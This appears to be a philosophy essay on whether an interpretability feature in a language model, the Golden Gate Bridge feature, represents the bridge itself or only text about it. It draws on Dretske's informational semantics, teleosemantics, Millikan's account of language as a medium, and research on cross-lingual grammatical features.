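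The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them upwards to their deaths. The bacteria then seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen-free sediment is, but the magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly. Dretske concluded that nothing settles which reading is right for an organism that has just one way of detecting something.

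He thought that a second way of detecting it would help. Garson sets out the reasoning, which we can illustrate with a snake. The snake can produce a pattern on an animal's retina, $S_1$, or a sound in its ear, $S_2$, and either is enough to trigger an internal state $R$. $R$ isn't about $S_1$, because there is just as much reason to say it's about $S_2$, and the same argument rules out $S_2$. The snake itself seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary.

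Garson points out that this requires only a mechanism that turns several kinds of input into one kind of state. Perceptual constancy is one way to do that, but the standard examples involve a single sense, such as vision. Dretske's argument also applies to a state that sight, sound and touch can each trigger, which makes it easier to extend to names and photographs.

### The argument applied to features

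Restated for the bridge feature, the argument goes like this:

1. The feature responds to inputs about the bridge in many surface forms, and none of those forms is necessary.
2. It rarely responds to inputs about other subjects, even if their surface form is similar.
3. If several kinds of input can each trigger a state, the state isn't about one of those kinds rather than the others.
4. The bridge is the only thing that the inputs in question have in common, apart from arbitrary combinations.
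5. If a state is about anything, it is about what its usual triggers have in common.
6. So if the feature is about anything, it is about the bridge.

The conclusion is conditional because a state can respond reliably to something without representing it. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián distinguish why a state represents one thing rather than another from why it represents anything at all. They argue that statistical relations can't explain the latter, because such relations are much more widespread than representations.

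Adding more routes doesn't fix this. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) gives a counterexample to a theory by the philosopher Dan Lloyd that is closely related to Dretske's. On Lloyd's theory, a state represents an event if it depends on several channels that all lead back to that event and it also affects behaviour or other representations. In the counterexample, one domino knocks over two others, which together knock over a fourth, and this sets off a row that starts a motor. The fall of the fourth domino carries information about the fall of the first, but it doesn't represent it in the way a thought would.

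### Features that link the appearances of one thing

The first two premises are empirical, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* why we should expect them to be true. A language model has to predict what comes after "San Francisco's most famous landmark", after "the iconic 'International Orange' bridge", and after similar descriptions in hundreds of languages. It will make better predictions if it links these descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the resulting feature functions much like a human concept. It lets the model recognise one thing in its many appearances, which they call "same-tracking", a term they borrow from the philosopher Ruth Millikan.

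They support the claim of selectivity with Templeton and colleagues' finding that the feature reaches its highest values only when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. They also mention, as evidence that the model uses the feature, a version of Claude that Anthropic briefly made public with the feature turned up. It answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when someone asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

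Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature as a dimension along which a model has learned to tell inputs apart because doing so helps with its task. A model will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if that helps it continue "a famous bridge in America", but not if the distinction never affects the next token.

This account supports the claim that the model groups different presentations of the bridge together and uses the grouping, which is much more than matching strings. It doesn't show that the feature refers to the bridge, because the model learns to tell inputs apart and the bridge isn't an input. Beckmann and Queloz write of the bridge being "present in the input context", but the context contains a description or a picture of it. A model could group these inputs equally well, and make the same predictions, if its feature stood for discussions and pictures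 of the bridge rather than the bridge itself.

They also avoid generalising from the bridge feature to all features. Some features concern the model's own task, such as recognising a joke or refusing a request. They note that researchers still disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's genuine features, since some of the features the autoencoders produce reflect statistical artefacts or don't generalise to new data.

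### A thousand inputs

The main objection to the argument is that its fourth premise rules out arbitrary combinations too quickly. In the comments on the Brains blog post, the philosopher Dan Ryder agrees with Dretske that an experience is more plausibly about an object than about any *particular* pattern of receptor activity. But he asks why we shouldn't say it is about the disjunction of all those patterns. The experience is at least as reliable a guide to the disjunction as to the object.

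Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are about the Golden Gate Bridge. Those 100 consist of 25 each of English texts, Chinese texts, Vietnamese texts and photographs. One of the model's features fires on 24 of the 25 inputs in each group and on 4 of the other 900 inputs, so it fires on 100 inputs in all.

| What the feature might be about | Inputs covered | Firings among them | Probability of this, given firing | Probability of firing, given this |
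|---|---|---|---|---|
| The English form | 25 | 24 | 24% | 96% |
| The bridge | 100 | 96 | 96% | 96% |
| Any of the four forms | 100 | 96 | 96% | 96% |
| Any of the inputs that made it fire | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

Dretske's reasoning works well against the idea that the feature represents the English form. When the feature fires, the input is in that form only 24 per cent of the time, but it is about the bridge 96 per cent of the time. The same figures don't help us choose between the bridge and "any of the four forms", because both cover exactly the same 100 inputs. Testing more languages wouldn't help either, because if the feature also fired on Russian text about the bridge, we could just add Russian to the list.

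The last row is a bigger problem. It includes the feature's four mistakes, so it fits the firings perfectly. By the strict standard of Dretske's 1981 theory, the feature doesn't carry the information that the input is about the bridge, since 96 per cent isn't certainty. It does carry the information that the input is one of those that make it fire. Ryder makes the same point about perception, where the disjunction of stimuli is a better match than the object because we sometimes misperceive. Aizawa gives the general rule, which is that for any two candidates $A$ and $B$,

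$$P(A \mid r) \le P(A \text{ or } B \mid r)$$

A theory that always chose the most probable candidate could never select "cow" over "cow or horse", because the disjunction is always at least as probable. Lloyd avoids this by allowing only natural events to count, but then that restriction, rather than the probabilities, rules out the disjunction.

More recent theories compare probabilities instead of requiring certainty. Artiga and Sebastián discuss one by Usher, which requires, among other things, that the thing a state represents make that state more likely than anything else does. This is the comparison in the last column of the table, where even the English form does as well as the bridge. Artiga and Sebastián argue that theories of this kind tend to pick out causes that are too close to the state. For example, neuroscientists usually take a certain area of the brain to represent faces,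 but its activity will normally correlate better with earlier activity in the visual system than with faces.

Proponents also object to making a feature's content depend on how common things are. If the researcher had used 9,000 inputs about other things instead of 900, and the feature had made mistakes at the same rate, it would have fired on 40 of them. The probability that an input was about the bridge when the feature fired would have fallen from 96 to about 71 per cent, even though the feature itself was unchanged.

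### Preferring the least disjunctive cause

One reply to the disjunction objection is that content should follow the simplest common cause. Peter Schulte takes this view in a 2018 paper on perception. The paper builds on work by Karen Neander, who held that a perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. In *Perceptual representations* (2015), Schulte had argued for combining some of Burge's insights with a theory of content based on functions.

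Schulte adds to this, as Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, by requiring that a constancy mechanism produce the state. He then looks at the state's normal causes, which are the sorts of causes that triggered it in the past when natural selection favoured the system. The object was present every time, but no particular retinal pattern was, because the patterns varied. Balthazar points out that this works only if the patterns did vary in the past. The disjunction of all the patterns was also present every time, so Schulte adds that the state represents the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. If there is still a tie, the state represents the most immediate of the tied causes.

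Schulte illustrates the last condition with an imaginary insect that turns red when it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and have evolved to snap only at the red insects. Under Neander's rule, a state is about the more distant of two causes if the nearer one carries information about the more distant one and not the other way round. This would seem to make the toad's state about potassium, though Neander thought that perception was about visible properties. Schulte's condition makes the state about redness, because redness is the more immediate cause.

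Garson has three objections to Schulte's theory. First, he thinks Schulte gives no reason to require constancy mechanisms in particular, since Schulte's argument for them is the one Dretske used for any mechanism that turns many inputs into one state. Schulte could reply that he is only trying to explain perception, but Garson considers the wider scope of Dretske's theory an advantage. Second, he finds the naturalness condition ad hoc, because it gives the right answer but doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content. Third, he thinks the potassium example is about which property the toad's state attributes to the insect and has nothing to do with distance.

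Of these complaints, the one about naturalness matters most for the bridge feature, because the naturalness condition is what would rule out "any of the four forms". There is also some evidence that the condition is false. Ryder points out that some of our concepts are disjunctive. Jade, for instance, is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Artiga and Sebastián describe surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but have exactly the same effect on the eye. They think it natural to say that the resulting brain state represents one mixture or the other. Schulte's condition allows disjunctive content when there is no simpler normal cause, so such cases count against it only if there was a simpler cause and the state isn't about that cause. Jade might be an example, since the two minerals look similar but we don't use "jade" for everything that looks that way.

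Balthazar argues that even if we exclude disjunctions, a single property of the stimulus may remain. Whenever a visual system that follows the brightest-is-white rule correctly detects a white surface, one region of the light reaching the eye is the brightest. Being the brightest region isn't a disjunctive property. It depends on a comparison between regions, so it might seem less natural than being white, but Balthazar replies that the colour of a surface also depends on comparisons, because which light a material absorbs depends on the differences between the energy levels its electrons can occupy. And if we define colour as a disposition to reflect certain wavelengths, very different physical structures can produce the same disposition, which makes colour itself look disjunctive.

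A similar difficulty arises for the feature, which might represent "a text or picture about the bridge" rather than the bridge itself. That content isn't a list of strings, and it describes what all 100 bridge inputs have in common. It may be less natural than the bridge, because we have to mention the bridge to define it. But if the two are equally natural, Schulte's condition of immediacy favours the text or picture, which is nearer to the model. Garson's complaint about the condition doesn't help here, because the bridge and a text about it are different objects, not two properties of the same one. Schulte's theory covers only perception, so this doesn't count against it, but we can't simply borrow the theory to show that the feature is about the bridge.

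### Learning new signs

Dretske answered the disjunction objection by arguing that some creatures can learn new signs. Garson imagines a kangaroo rat that can already detect rattlesnakes by sight and sound and can learn to recognise them by smell. At any given time, a finite list of stimuli will trigger its snake state. But the list can always get longer while the stimuli on it still indicate a snake, so no particular list gives the content of the state throughout the rat's life.

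Ryder doubts that the list is infinite, though it may be very long. He also doesn't see why the function of a state has to stay the same while an animal learns. The rat still needs to avoid snakes, but it can meet that need with states that have different functions. Learning often changes what our concepts are about, for example when students who have been confusing mass with weight learn to separate them. And if learning only adds signs, the longest list is right at all times. Dretske could reply that animals also drop signs, but Ryder asks how we could tell whether an animal has dropped a genuine sign or has just stopped making a mistake.

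Garson improves on Dretske's reply. He thinks Dretske was wrong to allow that the state's content is a list, even at a single time. Different rats learn different signs, so no mechanism shared by the whole species has the function of responding to any particular list. The rats share a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli each rat has learned to treat as signs.

This deals with the longest list, but it introduces a new candidate for what the state is about. "A stimulus that learning has recruited" describes something at the rat's senses, isn't a list, and applies at every stage of the rat's life. To explain why the state is about snakes instead, we would have to make the plausible claim that the learning mechanism exists because it recruited signs of snakes and so kept rats alive. But then the state is about snakes because of what the mechanism was selected for, and the variety of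 the signs is not enough by itself.

Other philosophers have questioned the appeal to learning. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that it doesn't even do what Dretske wanted it to do, which was to show that misrepresentation is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that innate perceptual systems seem able to misrepresent things without any learning. Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement by 1988.

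In a 2022 reply to Garson, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Schulte maintains that Garson's criticisms miss their target and that Dretske's solution has two problems, one empirical and the other about functions that change. Garson's proposal does depend heavily on empirical facts. He says the disjunction problem doesn't arise for animals that can learn new signs in this way, but that leaves no solution for animals that can't. The worry about changing functions is close to Ryder's. If learning a new smell gives the rat's mechanism a new function, there may be no single function for the content to match.

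### A new name in a prompt

A language model learns new signs during training, as training adjusts its weights to handle more phrases and languages. The weights stay fixed after that. If the list of inputs that trigger the bridge feature is then fixed too, the model is in the same position as an animal that can't learn. But a model can also learn from a prompt.

A user could write that "Ostrel" will mean the Golden Gate Bridge for the rest of the conversation, and then ask what colour Ostrel is. A capable model will answer orange. The user could also introduce a cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet, so that "Golden" becomes "Hpmefo". Beckmann and Queloz describe a mechanism that could make the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature respond to such names. Attention can retrieve the feature from earlier tokens and strengthen it at a later one, as it does when a text about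 San Francisco goes on to mention "the bridge". It could likewise copy the feature from the user's definition to later uses of "Ostrel".

The right answer wouldn't prove that this had happened, because the model could look up the definition only when it needs the colour. A researcher would have to measure the feature's activation on the word "Ostrel". It should be low before the definition and high afterwards, and it should stay low if the user instead says the word means the Brooklyn Bridge.

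Even if the feature passed this test, a sceptic could deny that the model had learned a new sign. With its weights fixed, the model gives a fixed response to each possible sequence of tokens. If it has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and can read at most $N$ of them at once, the number of possible sequences is

$$V + V^2 + \dots + V^N$$

This number is enormous but finite. The definition and the later use of "Ostrel" both occur in one of these sequences, so the full list of sequences that trigger the feature was already fixed when training ended.

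This objection seems to apply to rats as well. We could treat everything that has ever reached a rat's senses as one long stimulus. If the rat's brain works deterministically, each possible history has a fixed response, and learning a smell adds nothing to the list of histories and responses. Someone who accepts Dretske's reply for rats must therefore reject this way of counting stimuli, and it is hard to see why they should use it for models. Dretske's argument requires only that the signs can change, not that a new one lasts for any particular length of time. It therefore doesn't matter to the argument that the model loses the new name when the conversation ends, whereas the rat may remember the smell for life.

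A more important difference is how the new sign becomes connected to the thing. The rat learns the smell because snakes give it off. If they stopped, the smell would no longer be a useful sign, and the rat might learn to ignore it. The model connects "Ostrel" with the bridge because a sentence in the prompt links the two, and the bridge itself plays no part. The model could learn a name for an imaginary bridge in the same way.

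People can also learn a name from a definition and use it to think about a real thing, because they could already think about that thing. Someone who can think about the Golden Gate Bridge can start calling it Ostrel, and the new name takes its reference from the old one. Learning "Ostrel" may give the model's feature another trigger, but it doesn't change whether the feature is about the bridge or only about talk of the bridge.

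## The case that invariance shows only abstract textual categories

Someone who doubts that the bridge feature is about the bridge can say that it is about a single property that the input texts share, rather than a long list of strings. English, Chinese and Vietnamese passages about the Golden Gate Bridge share a topic as well as the bridge itself. Their names for the bridge are translations of one another, and their writers share certain beliefs, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. The argument that the feature is about the bridge relied on the assumption that only the bridge unites the inputs in a non-arbitrary way. On the textual-category view, several other things do too, and all of them are closer to the model than the bridge is.

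### What the passages share

A translation class, meaning a set of expressions that translators use for one another, is too narrow a candidate if the feature also responds to descriptions of the bridge. "Golden Gate Bridge" and "金門大橋" belong to the same class, but "the suspension bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" doesn't, because nobody would translate the name that way. The writers' beliefs cover the description, since whoever wrote it had the bridge in mind. A topic also covers it, along with passages that never name the bridge.

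We have to mention the bridge to define this topic, just as we have to mention Lisbon to explain what the letters in one bin of a mail-sorting machine have in common. The machine may put every letter for Lisbon in that bin, whether the address is typed or handwritten and whether it says "Lisbon" or "Lisboa". But it is still sorting letters, and whether it has sorted one correctly depends on the address. If an earthquake destroyed Lisbon overnight, a letter addressed there would still belong in that bin.

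A model could also arguably develop invariant features even if there were nothing outside the text for them to represent. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing, and thinks it would probably still predict the next word well. We can extend his example by supposing that the language has two dialects, with different words but the same patterns of use, and that some texts mix them. The model would have less to learn if it used the same features for matching words in both dialects, so it plausibly would. Those features would be invariant across dialects, but they couldn't refer to anything beyond the language.

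Unlike this imaginary language, real text has many patterns that come from the world. "Orange" often follows "the bridge is painted" because people are describing an orange bridge. Grindrod himself warns against inferring too much from the fact that a model sees only text, since a statistical analysis can uncover variables that nobody marked in the data. In one well-known case, the step from "man" to "woman" in a space of word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though the training text contained no labels for sex. The example of the artificial language therefore leaves open what features learned from real text represent, but it does make it hard to argue that they must represent things just because they are invariant.

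### Letters and fonts

A simpler example of the same problem is Dretske's program for recognising the letter A, which gives the same response to very different shapes. This is good evidence that the program's state is about the letter, but nobody would take it as evidence that the state is about anything the letter stands for.

The same is true of whole words. If a program recognises "Paris" in any typeface, in Braille and in Morse code, its state is about the word, or at most the spelling, and we could build such a program without connecting it to France in any way. Changing the font can show that the state is about the letters rather than the ink, but no number of fonts can show that it is about the city.

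Translation changes more than a font does, so the comparison isn't decisive. Different instances of the letter A look alike because people copied them from earlier ones, but names for one thing in different languages needn't have a common ancestor. For example, Germany is "Deutschland" in German, "Allemagne" in French, "Niemcy" in Polish and "Saksa" in Finnish, and these names have separate origins. They are connected because people use them for the same country. The Golden Gate Bridge supports this reply less well, because "金門大橋" and "Cầu Cổng Vàng" both translate the English name. A feature that responds to all three might be following a family of copied names, much as the program follows a family of copied letters. Features for things with independently coined names would be better evidence, though such names still share a topic.

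### Grammar shared across languages

Some features that stay the same across languages seem to be about language itself. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and Aya-23-8B, a model of similar size designed to handle 23 languages.

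They took sentences in those 23 languages from a collection in which linguists had marked the grammar of each word. For each property and language, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the model's middle-layer activations. They also trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the same layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

To find the features that each probe relied on, they estimated how much its score would change if a feature's activation changed. The basic approximation is

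$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $m$ is the probe's score, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's activation on a sentence with the property, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its activation on a comparison sentence without it. The derivative measures how steeply the score changes with the activation. If it is 0.5 and the activation falls from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. Brinkmann and colleagues used a slower and more accurate version of this method.

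They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the sets across languages. They measured overlap as the number of features in common divided by the number in either set. It was as high as 50 per cent for some properties, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was mostly similar in the two models, so a model doesn't seem to need training data balanced across languages to develop shared features.

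Brinkmann and colleagues then tested the probes again with features removed. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the average performance of Llama's probes to 61 per cent, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64 per cent, so most of the drop came from a fairly small group of very multilingual features.

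A probe is a separate classifier, and the model might not use the information that the probe finds. So Brinkmann and colleagues also set single features to extreme values while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the grammar of the translation in the intended way, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one, and it rarely disturbed the other properties they checked. But for some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough. They also had to tune the values separately for different properties and languages, and the values often lay outside the normal range and sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

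The features were fairly specific to each grammatical property. On average, the sets for two different properties shared 13.9 per cent of their features. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 per cent, which makes sense because many languages express both in one word, as French does with the pronoun "il".

### Why grammatical gender matters

Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the common language inside these models may consist of concepts rather than English words. But a concept can refer to a feature of language, such as grammatical gender. A French speaker calls the Golden Gate Bridge "il" and a German speaker calls it "sie" because the French word for a bridge is masculine and the German word is feminine. Neither speaker is wrong, because the bridge itself has no gender.

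Forks and spoons show how a feature for feminine gender would differ from a feature for forks.

| Word | Meaning | Would a feature for feminine gender respond? | Would a feature for forks respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German "die Gabel" | fork | yes | yes |
| Spanish "el tenedor" | fork | no | yes |
| German "der Löffel" | spoon | no | no |
| Spanish "la cuchara" | spoon | yes | no |

Each feature is invariant across the two languages and selective within them. If that were enough for a feature to represent something outside language, the gender feature would do so too. But nothing outside language unites feminine nouns such as the German word for "fork" and the Spanish word for "spoon", so invariance across languages can't be sufficient.

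Grammatical gender applies to thousands of nouns for things without a sex, and it can even conflict with sex, as in the neuter German word for a girl, "Mädchen". But words for women are usually feminine, so gender may not be purely linguistic. The probes could have picked up some of their information from sentences about men and women, and feature 22860 might partly respond to people's sex. Testing the feature on nouns for sexless things, such as cutlery, would help to find out. Number and tense are less useful for the argument because they usually correspond to something outside language, namely how many things there are and when an event happened. They don't always match it, since English "scissors" is plural and German "Schere" is singular, though both can refer to a single tool.

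A defender of content about things can use the table to give a better reply, by asking for invariance under changes that preserve the thing, whatever they do to the grammar. The fork feature meets this standard because it responds in the same way when translation changes the grammar but keeps the fork, while the gender feature does not. The bridge feature also seems to pass, since it responds to both French and German text about the bridge. This rules out grammatical gender as its content, but a good translation preserves the topic as well as the thing, so the feature could still represent only a textual category. To separate the two, we would need cases in which the word appears without the thing, or the thing without the word.

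### The doorbell test

Dretske had a test for causes too far away to be what an experience represents, and it seems to support the textual-category view. When a visitor presses a doorbell button, the sound carries information about both the bell and the button, but we hear only the bell. According to *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Dretske explained this by saying that the experience gives the bell "primary representation" and the button "secondary representation". The information about the button depends on the link between the button and the bell, whereas the information about the bell doesn't.

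If a short circuit rings the doorbell when nobody is at the door, the sound still carries information about the bell but no longer carries any about the button. But if the button is rusty and squeaks, someone can hear it whether or not it is connected to the bell, so the button receives primary representation as well.

Dretske was discussing experience, so applying his definition to language models extends it. In this case, text about the bridge takes the place of the bell, and the bridge takes the place of the button. If workers painted the bridge green and everyone who writes about it went on calling it orange, the link between the colour and the text would be broken, but the model would receive the same text and its activations would be unchanged. They would still carry information about what people write, but none about the paint. By this test, the activations give primary representation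 to the text and at best secondary representation to the bridge. A model that takes only text has nothing like the squeak, whereas a photograph would show the green paint whatever people wrote.

The test isn't enough by itself, because it would also imply that we hear our eardrums rather than the bell. Our information about the bell depends on the link between the bell and our eardrums. Dretske appealed to constancy to solve this. Constancy moves the content outwards from the eardrums to the bell, and the doorbell test stops it from moving on to the button. The two ideas fit the textual-category view fairly well. Variation in names and languages would move a feature's content outwards from particular strings to the topic of the passage, and the doorbell test would stop it there.

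The feature alone may not even carry information about the bridge for the test to classify. A ringing bell indicates that someone is pressing the button now. But the bridge feature can respond equally to "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open", so its activation doesn't indicate which is true. It indicates that the passage concerns the bridge, which is a fact about the passage rather than the bridge.

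But this argument would also count against names. The name "Golden Gate Bridge" gives no information about the bridge, yet it refers to it. In *The Language - Thought Partnership* (2014), the American philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that a complete sentence has conditions under which it is true, and that a word's reference comes from what it contributes to those conditions. Similarly, the bridge feature might be part of a larger pattern of activations that represents the bridge as closed, and refer to the bridge because of its role in that pattern. On the textual view, however, the larger pattern might represent only that the passage describes the bridge as closed.

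### Models of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant defends a textual view of whole models instead of single features. He treats a language model like a map or a scientific model, which people use to draw conclusions about something else. He thinks what a model represents depends on the norms for using it correctly. Someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, whatever they intend it to represent. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production". Its makers decide what is appropriate when they filter the training text and reward some kinds of answer. On his view, when a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", its output represents the English word and not a kind of astronomical object.

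He argues for this partly from the way models split words into tokens. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", which don't correspond to pieces of anything in the world. This may be a reason to think the input represents words, but it is little evidence of what a feature in the middle of a model represents, because that feature depends on many tokens at once. Readers can likewise think about a bridge even though the letters on the page don't correspond to parts of it.

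Ruyant also argues that engineers who wanted a model of the world would have trained it on data from the world, not on texts. This is evidence about the purpose of the whole product, but it doesn't settle what a useful intermediate state inside it represents. A system for producing appropriate text might well need states that represent things. Ruyant himself points out that models contain a great deal of factual information, such as that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, and he uses this against the suggestion that they represent only the structure of language. Whether a text is appropriate therefore depends partly on facts about planets and bridges, so a textual category has to be much richer than a dictionary or a grammar.

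### Language as a medium

All of these arguments treat text as an object that stands between the model and the bridge, as the bell stands between the listener and the button. Millikan (1998), in *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds*, argues that speech is instead a direct medium for perceiving objects, as light is. We see a cup by means of the light it reflects, but we don't conclude that we see only light. On this view, we can perceive rain by seeing it through a window, by hearing it on a roof, or by hearing someone say "Hey, guys, it's raining!"

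Millikan's view of language follows from her view of concepts. She thinks that to have a concept of a thing is to be able to recognise it again, so that we can use what we learned about it before. A child may recognise its mother by her face, her voice and her smell. Hearing someone mention her is another way, and Millikan says that none of these ways is more basic than the rest. We don't need to have encountered the thing ourselves. Most people couldn't pick out a lump of molybdenum, but they can learn about it from what others say, and Millikan thinks that is enough to have the concept. She cites psychological evidence that people tend to believe what they hear unless they make an effort not to, much as they believe what they see. Distracting them with another task, such as counting backwards by threes, makes them more likely to believe what they hear.

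If she is right, a text-only model's relation to the bridge might be roughly like most people's relation to molybdenum, which they have only read or heard about. A feature that responds to the bridge's many names and descriptions would be what the model needed to keep track of one thing across varied texts. "Texts about the bridge" would still be a genuine category, but so is "patterns of light reflected by the cup", and we see the cup by means of those patterns.

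Millikan also has an answer to the doorbell test. The abstract of *Direct Perception Through Language* sets out her principle that if A is a sign of B, and B is a sign of C, then A is also a sign of C. A hum from the kitchen can be a sign that the fridge is running, and therefore that a power cut is over. The hum's information about the power depends on the fridge, but on her view the hum can be a sign of both. This removes one reason for denying that the feature is a sign of the bridge, but it gives no reason to choose the bridge over the text, because the feature would then be a sign of both.

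Millikan says that for people the choice depends on attention. We can attend to the rain, to the noise it makes or to the sentence that reports it. It is hard to say what would play this role in a language model. A listener who wants to know whether to take an umbrella can forget the exact words after understanding them. A model has to predict exact words, so it can't treat them merely as a way of finding out about the weather.

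Millikan's account of what we can have concepts of doesn't exclude textual categories either. In *Unicepts*, Millikan (2025) says that most of the kinds we recognise are real, meaning that we find them in the world rather than create them by classifying things. We can learn from some members of a real kind what to expect of others, and there has to be a reason why this works. In the 1998 paper, she counts copying as one such reason. Writers often copy one another, so after reading a few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, we can expect others to mention fog, orange paint and San Francisco. Such passages therefore seem to form a real kind too, and a model could be tracking that kind.

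### How testimony differs from light

Light reaches the eye according to physical laws, while words depend on conventions. When a dog turns its head, the light it reflects changes but the word "dog" does not. In *Hearing it rain*, Osorio-Kupferblum quotes Millikan as accepting this difference, and says that Millikan therefore compares perception with whole sentences instead of single words. Sentences do vary with what they describe, but the rules depend on the language. Millikan accepts that these rules change less systematically between communities than the rules for light change between kinds of lighting. A visual system can also allow for the distance of an unfamiliar object, whereas knowing that Germany is "Deutschland" in German doesn't help anyone work out that it is "Saksa" in Finnish.

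Words also leave out most of what perception provides. *Open MIND*'s *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* compares seeing a cup on a table with hearing someone in the next room say that there is one. The person who sees the cup also sees its shape, colour and position relative to them, so they can reach for it. Millikan replies that television doesn't show where a newscaster is in relation to the viewer either, and we still see the newscaster smile. This seems right about location, but the picture contains far more detail than a sentence. Osorio-Kupferblum adds that hearing a dog bark gives us a new experience of barking, whereas the sentence "A dog is barking" only calls up experiences we have already had. A text-only model has no such experiences and can call up only what it has learned from other text.

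The most serious difference between speech and light is that people can lie. In a commentary published with Millikan's 1998 paper, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler objects that only beings with intentions produce speech, whereas light often reaches us without anyone intending anything. "I am dying" gives one impression when a laughing eight-year-old says it and another when a tearful cancer patient does. Millikan replies that perception can mislead us as well. An oar looks bent in water, but we aren't tempted to believe it is.

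The reply works against the claim that a medium must be free of illusions. But refraction makes every half-submerged oar look bent in the same way, whereas a lie depends on what the liar wants, so detecting it often requires some idea of the speaker's motives. Even honest speech can require this. *Is verbal understanding an extended form of perception?* points out that someone in Paris who says "It's raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. So to use text as a guide to the world, a model may need to represent something about writers too. That wouldn't stop it from representing the bridge, just as allowing for a lens's distortion doesn't stop us from seeing what is on the other side.

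How far lying weakens the claim that features represent things depends on the theory of content. Suppose that one in 20 reports that the bridge is closed is false. A report then makes a closure only 95 per cent probable, so by Dretske's strict definition it doesn't carry the information that the bridge is closed. It still carries the information that someone wrote that it was, so Dretske's definition favours the view that features represent text. Millikan's theory requires much less reliability. People blink when something approaches their eyes, and Millikan notes that most of the things that trigger the reflex may never have been going to hit the eye. The reflex still has the function of protecting the eye, because it has done so often enough to be worth keeping. Likewise, descriptive sentences can have the function of producing true beliefs even though many speakers lie.

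This is also how Millikan chooses between the possible objects of a concept. Several commentators asked what makes a concept about one thing when someone using it sometimes mistakes other things for that thing. Millikan answers that it depends on the biological function of the mechanisms that form and adjust our concepts, which exist because they put our ancestors in touch with real things. Being able to recognise something under many names helps a concept serve its function, but it doesn't determine what the concept is about. A language model has no such ancestors, so on her approach we would have to look for a corresponding function in its training.

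## The case that training history fixes content, whatever the invariance

Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this approach and look for that function in how companies train language models. On their account, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, and only if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information. A feature could therefore respond to the Golden Gate Bridge under every name and still not represent it, if training didn't keep the feature because it carried information about the bridge.

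### Functions and mistakes

The idea of a function comes from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept past animals alive and the noise did not. Learning can also create functions, by strengthening some of an animal's responses and weakening others.

As in Dretske's later theory, a function sets a standard for what counts as an error. In the Kanizsa illusion, three dark discs with wedges cut out make people see the edges of a bright triangle that isn't there. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that neurons in an early visual area of the brain, whose function is to detect edges, can fire even though there is no edge. The firing counts as a mistake because of that function. Invariance doesn't set such a standard. In the example of the 1,000 inputs, the feature's four stray firings count as mistakes only if we have already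 decided that the feature is about the bridge.

On some versions of teleosemantics, a state's content depends mainly on what uses the state. In *Teleosemantics*, the philosopher David Papineau discusses vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. On this view, each call is true when the listener's response would help it survive. Running up a tree helps when there is a leopard, and the sound of the call alone doesn't make it helpful.

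The later layers of a language model respond to the bridge feature by making some tokens more likely, such as "orange". When this response is appropriate depends on what training rewarded. If training rewarded matching the next word of a text, the response is appropriate when the text continues with "orange", whereas if it rewarded telling the truth, the response is appropriate when the bridge is orange.

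Training history doesn't automatically solve the distality problem. A feature that tracks the bridge by tracking text would have two functions, just as the toad's visual system has the functions of responding to worms and to patterns on the retina. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss metaphysical worries about which content a state has, on the grounds that theories of content are scientific explanations. That may be fair when the candidate contents are very similar, but a bridge is quite different from a paragraph about it.

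### How the bridge gets into the training text

The condition about information is the easier one to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the world leaves an "imprint" on language because writers interact with the things they write about. Some of the imprint is in word order, as when Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" lists the coming, the seeing and the conquering in the order they happened. People can also think about quarks, ancient cities and enriched uranium when they have only heard of them from others.

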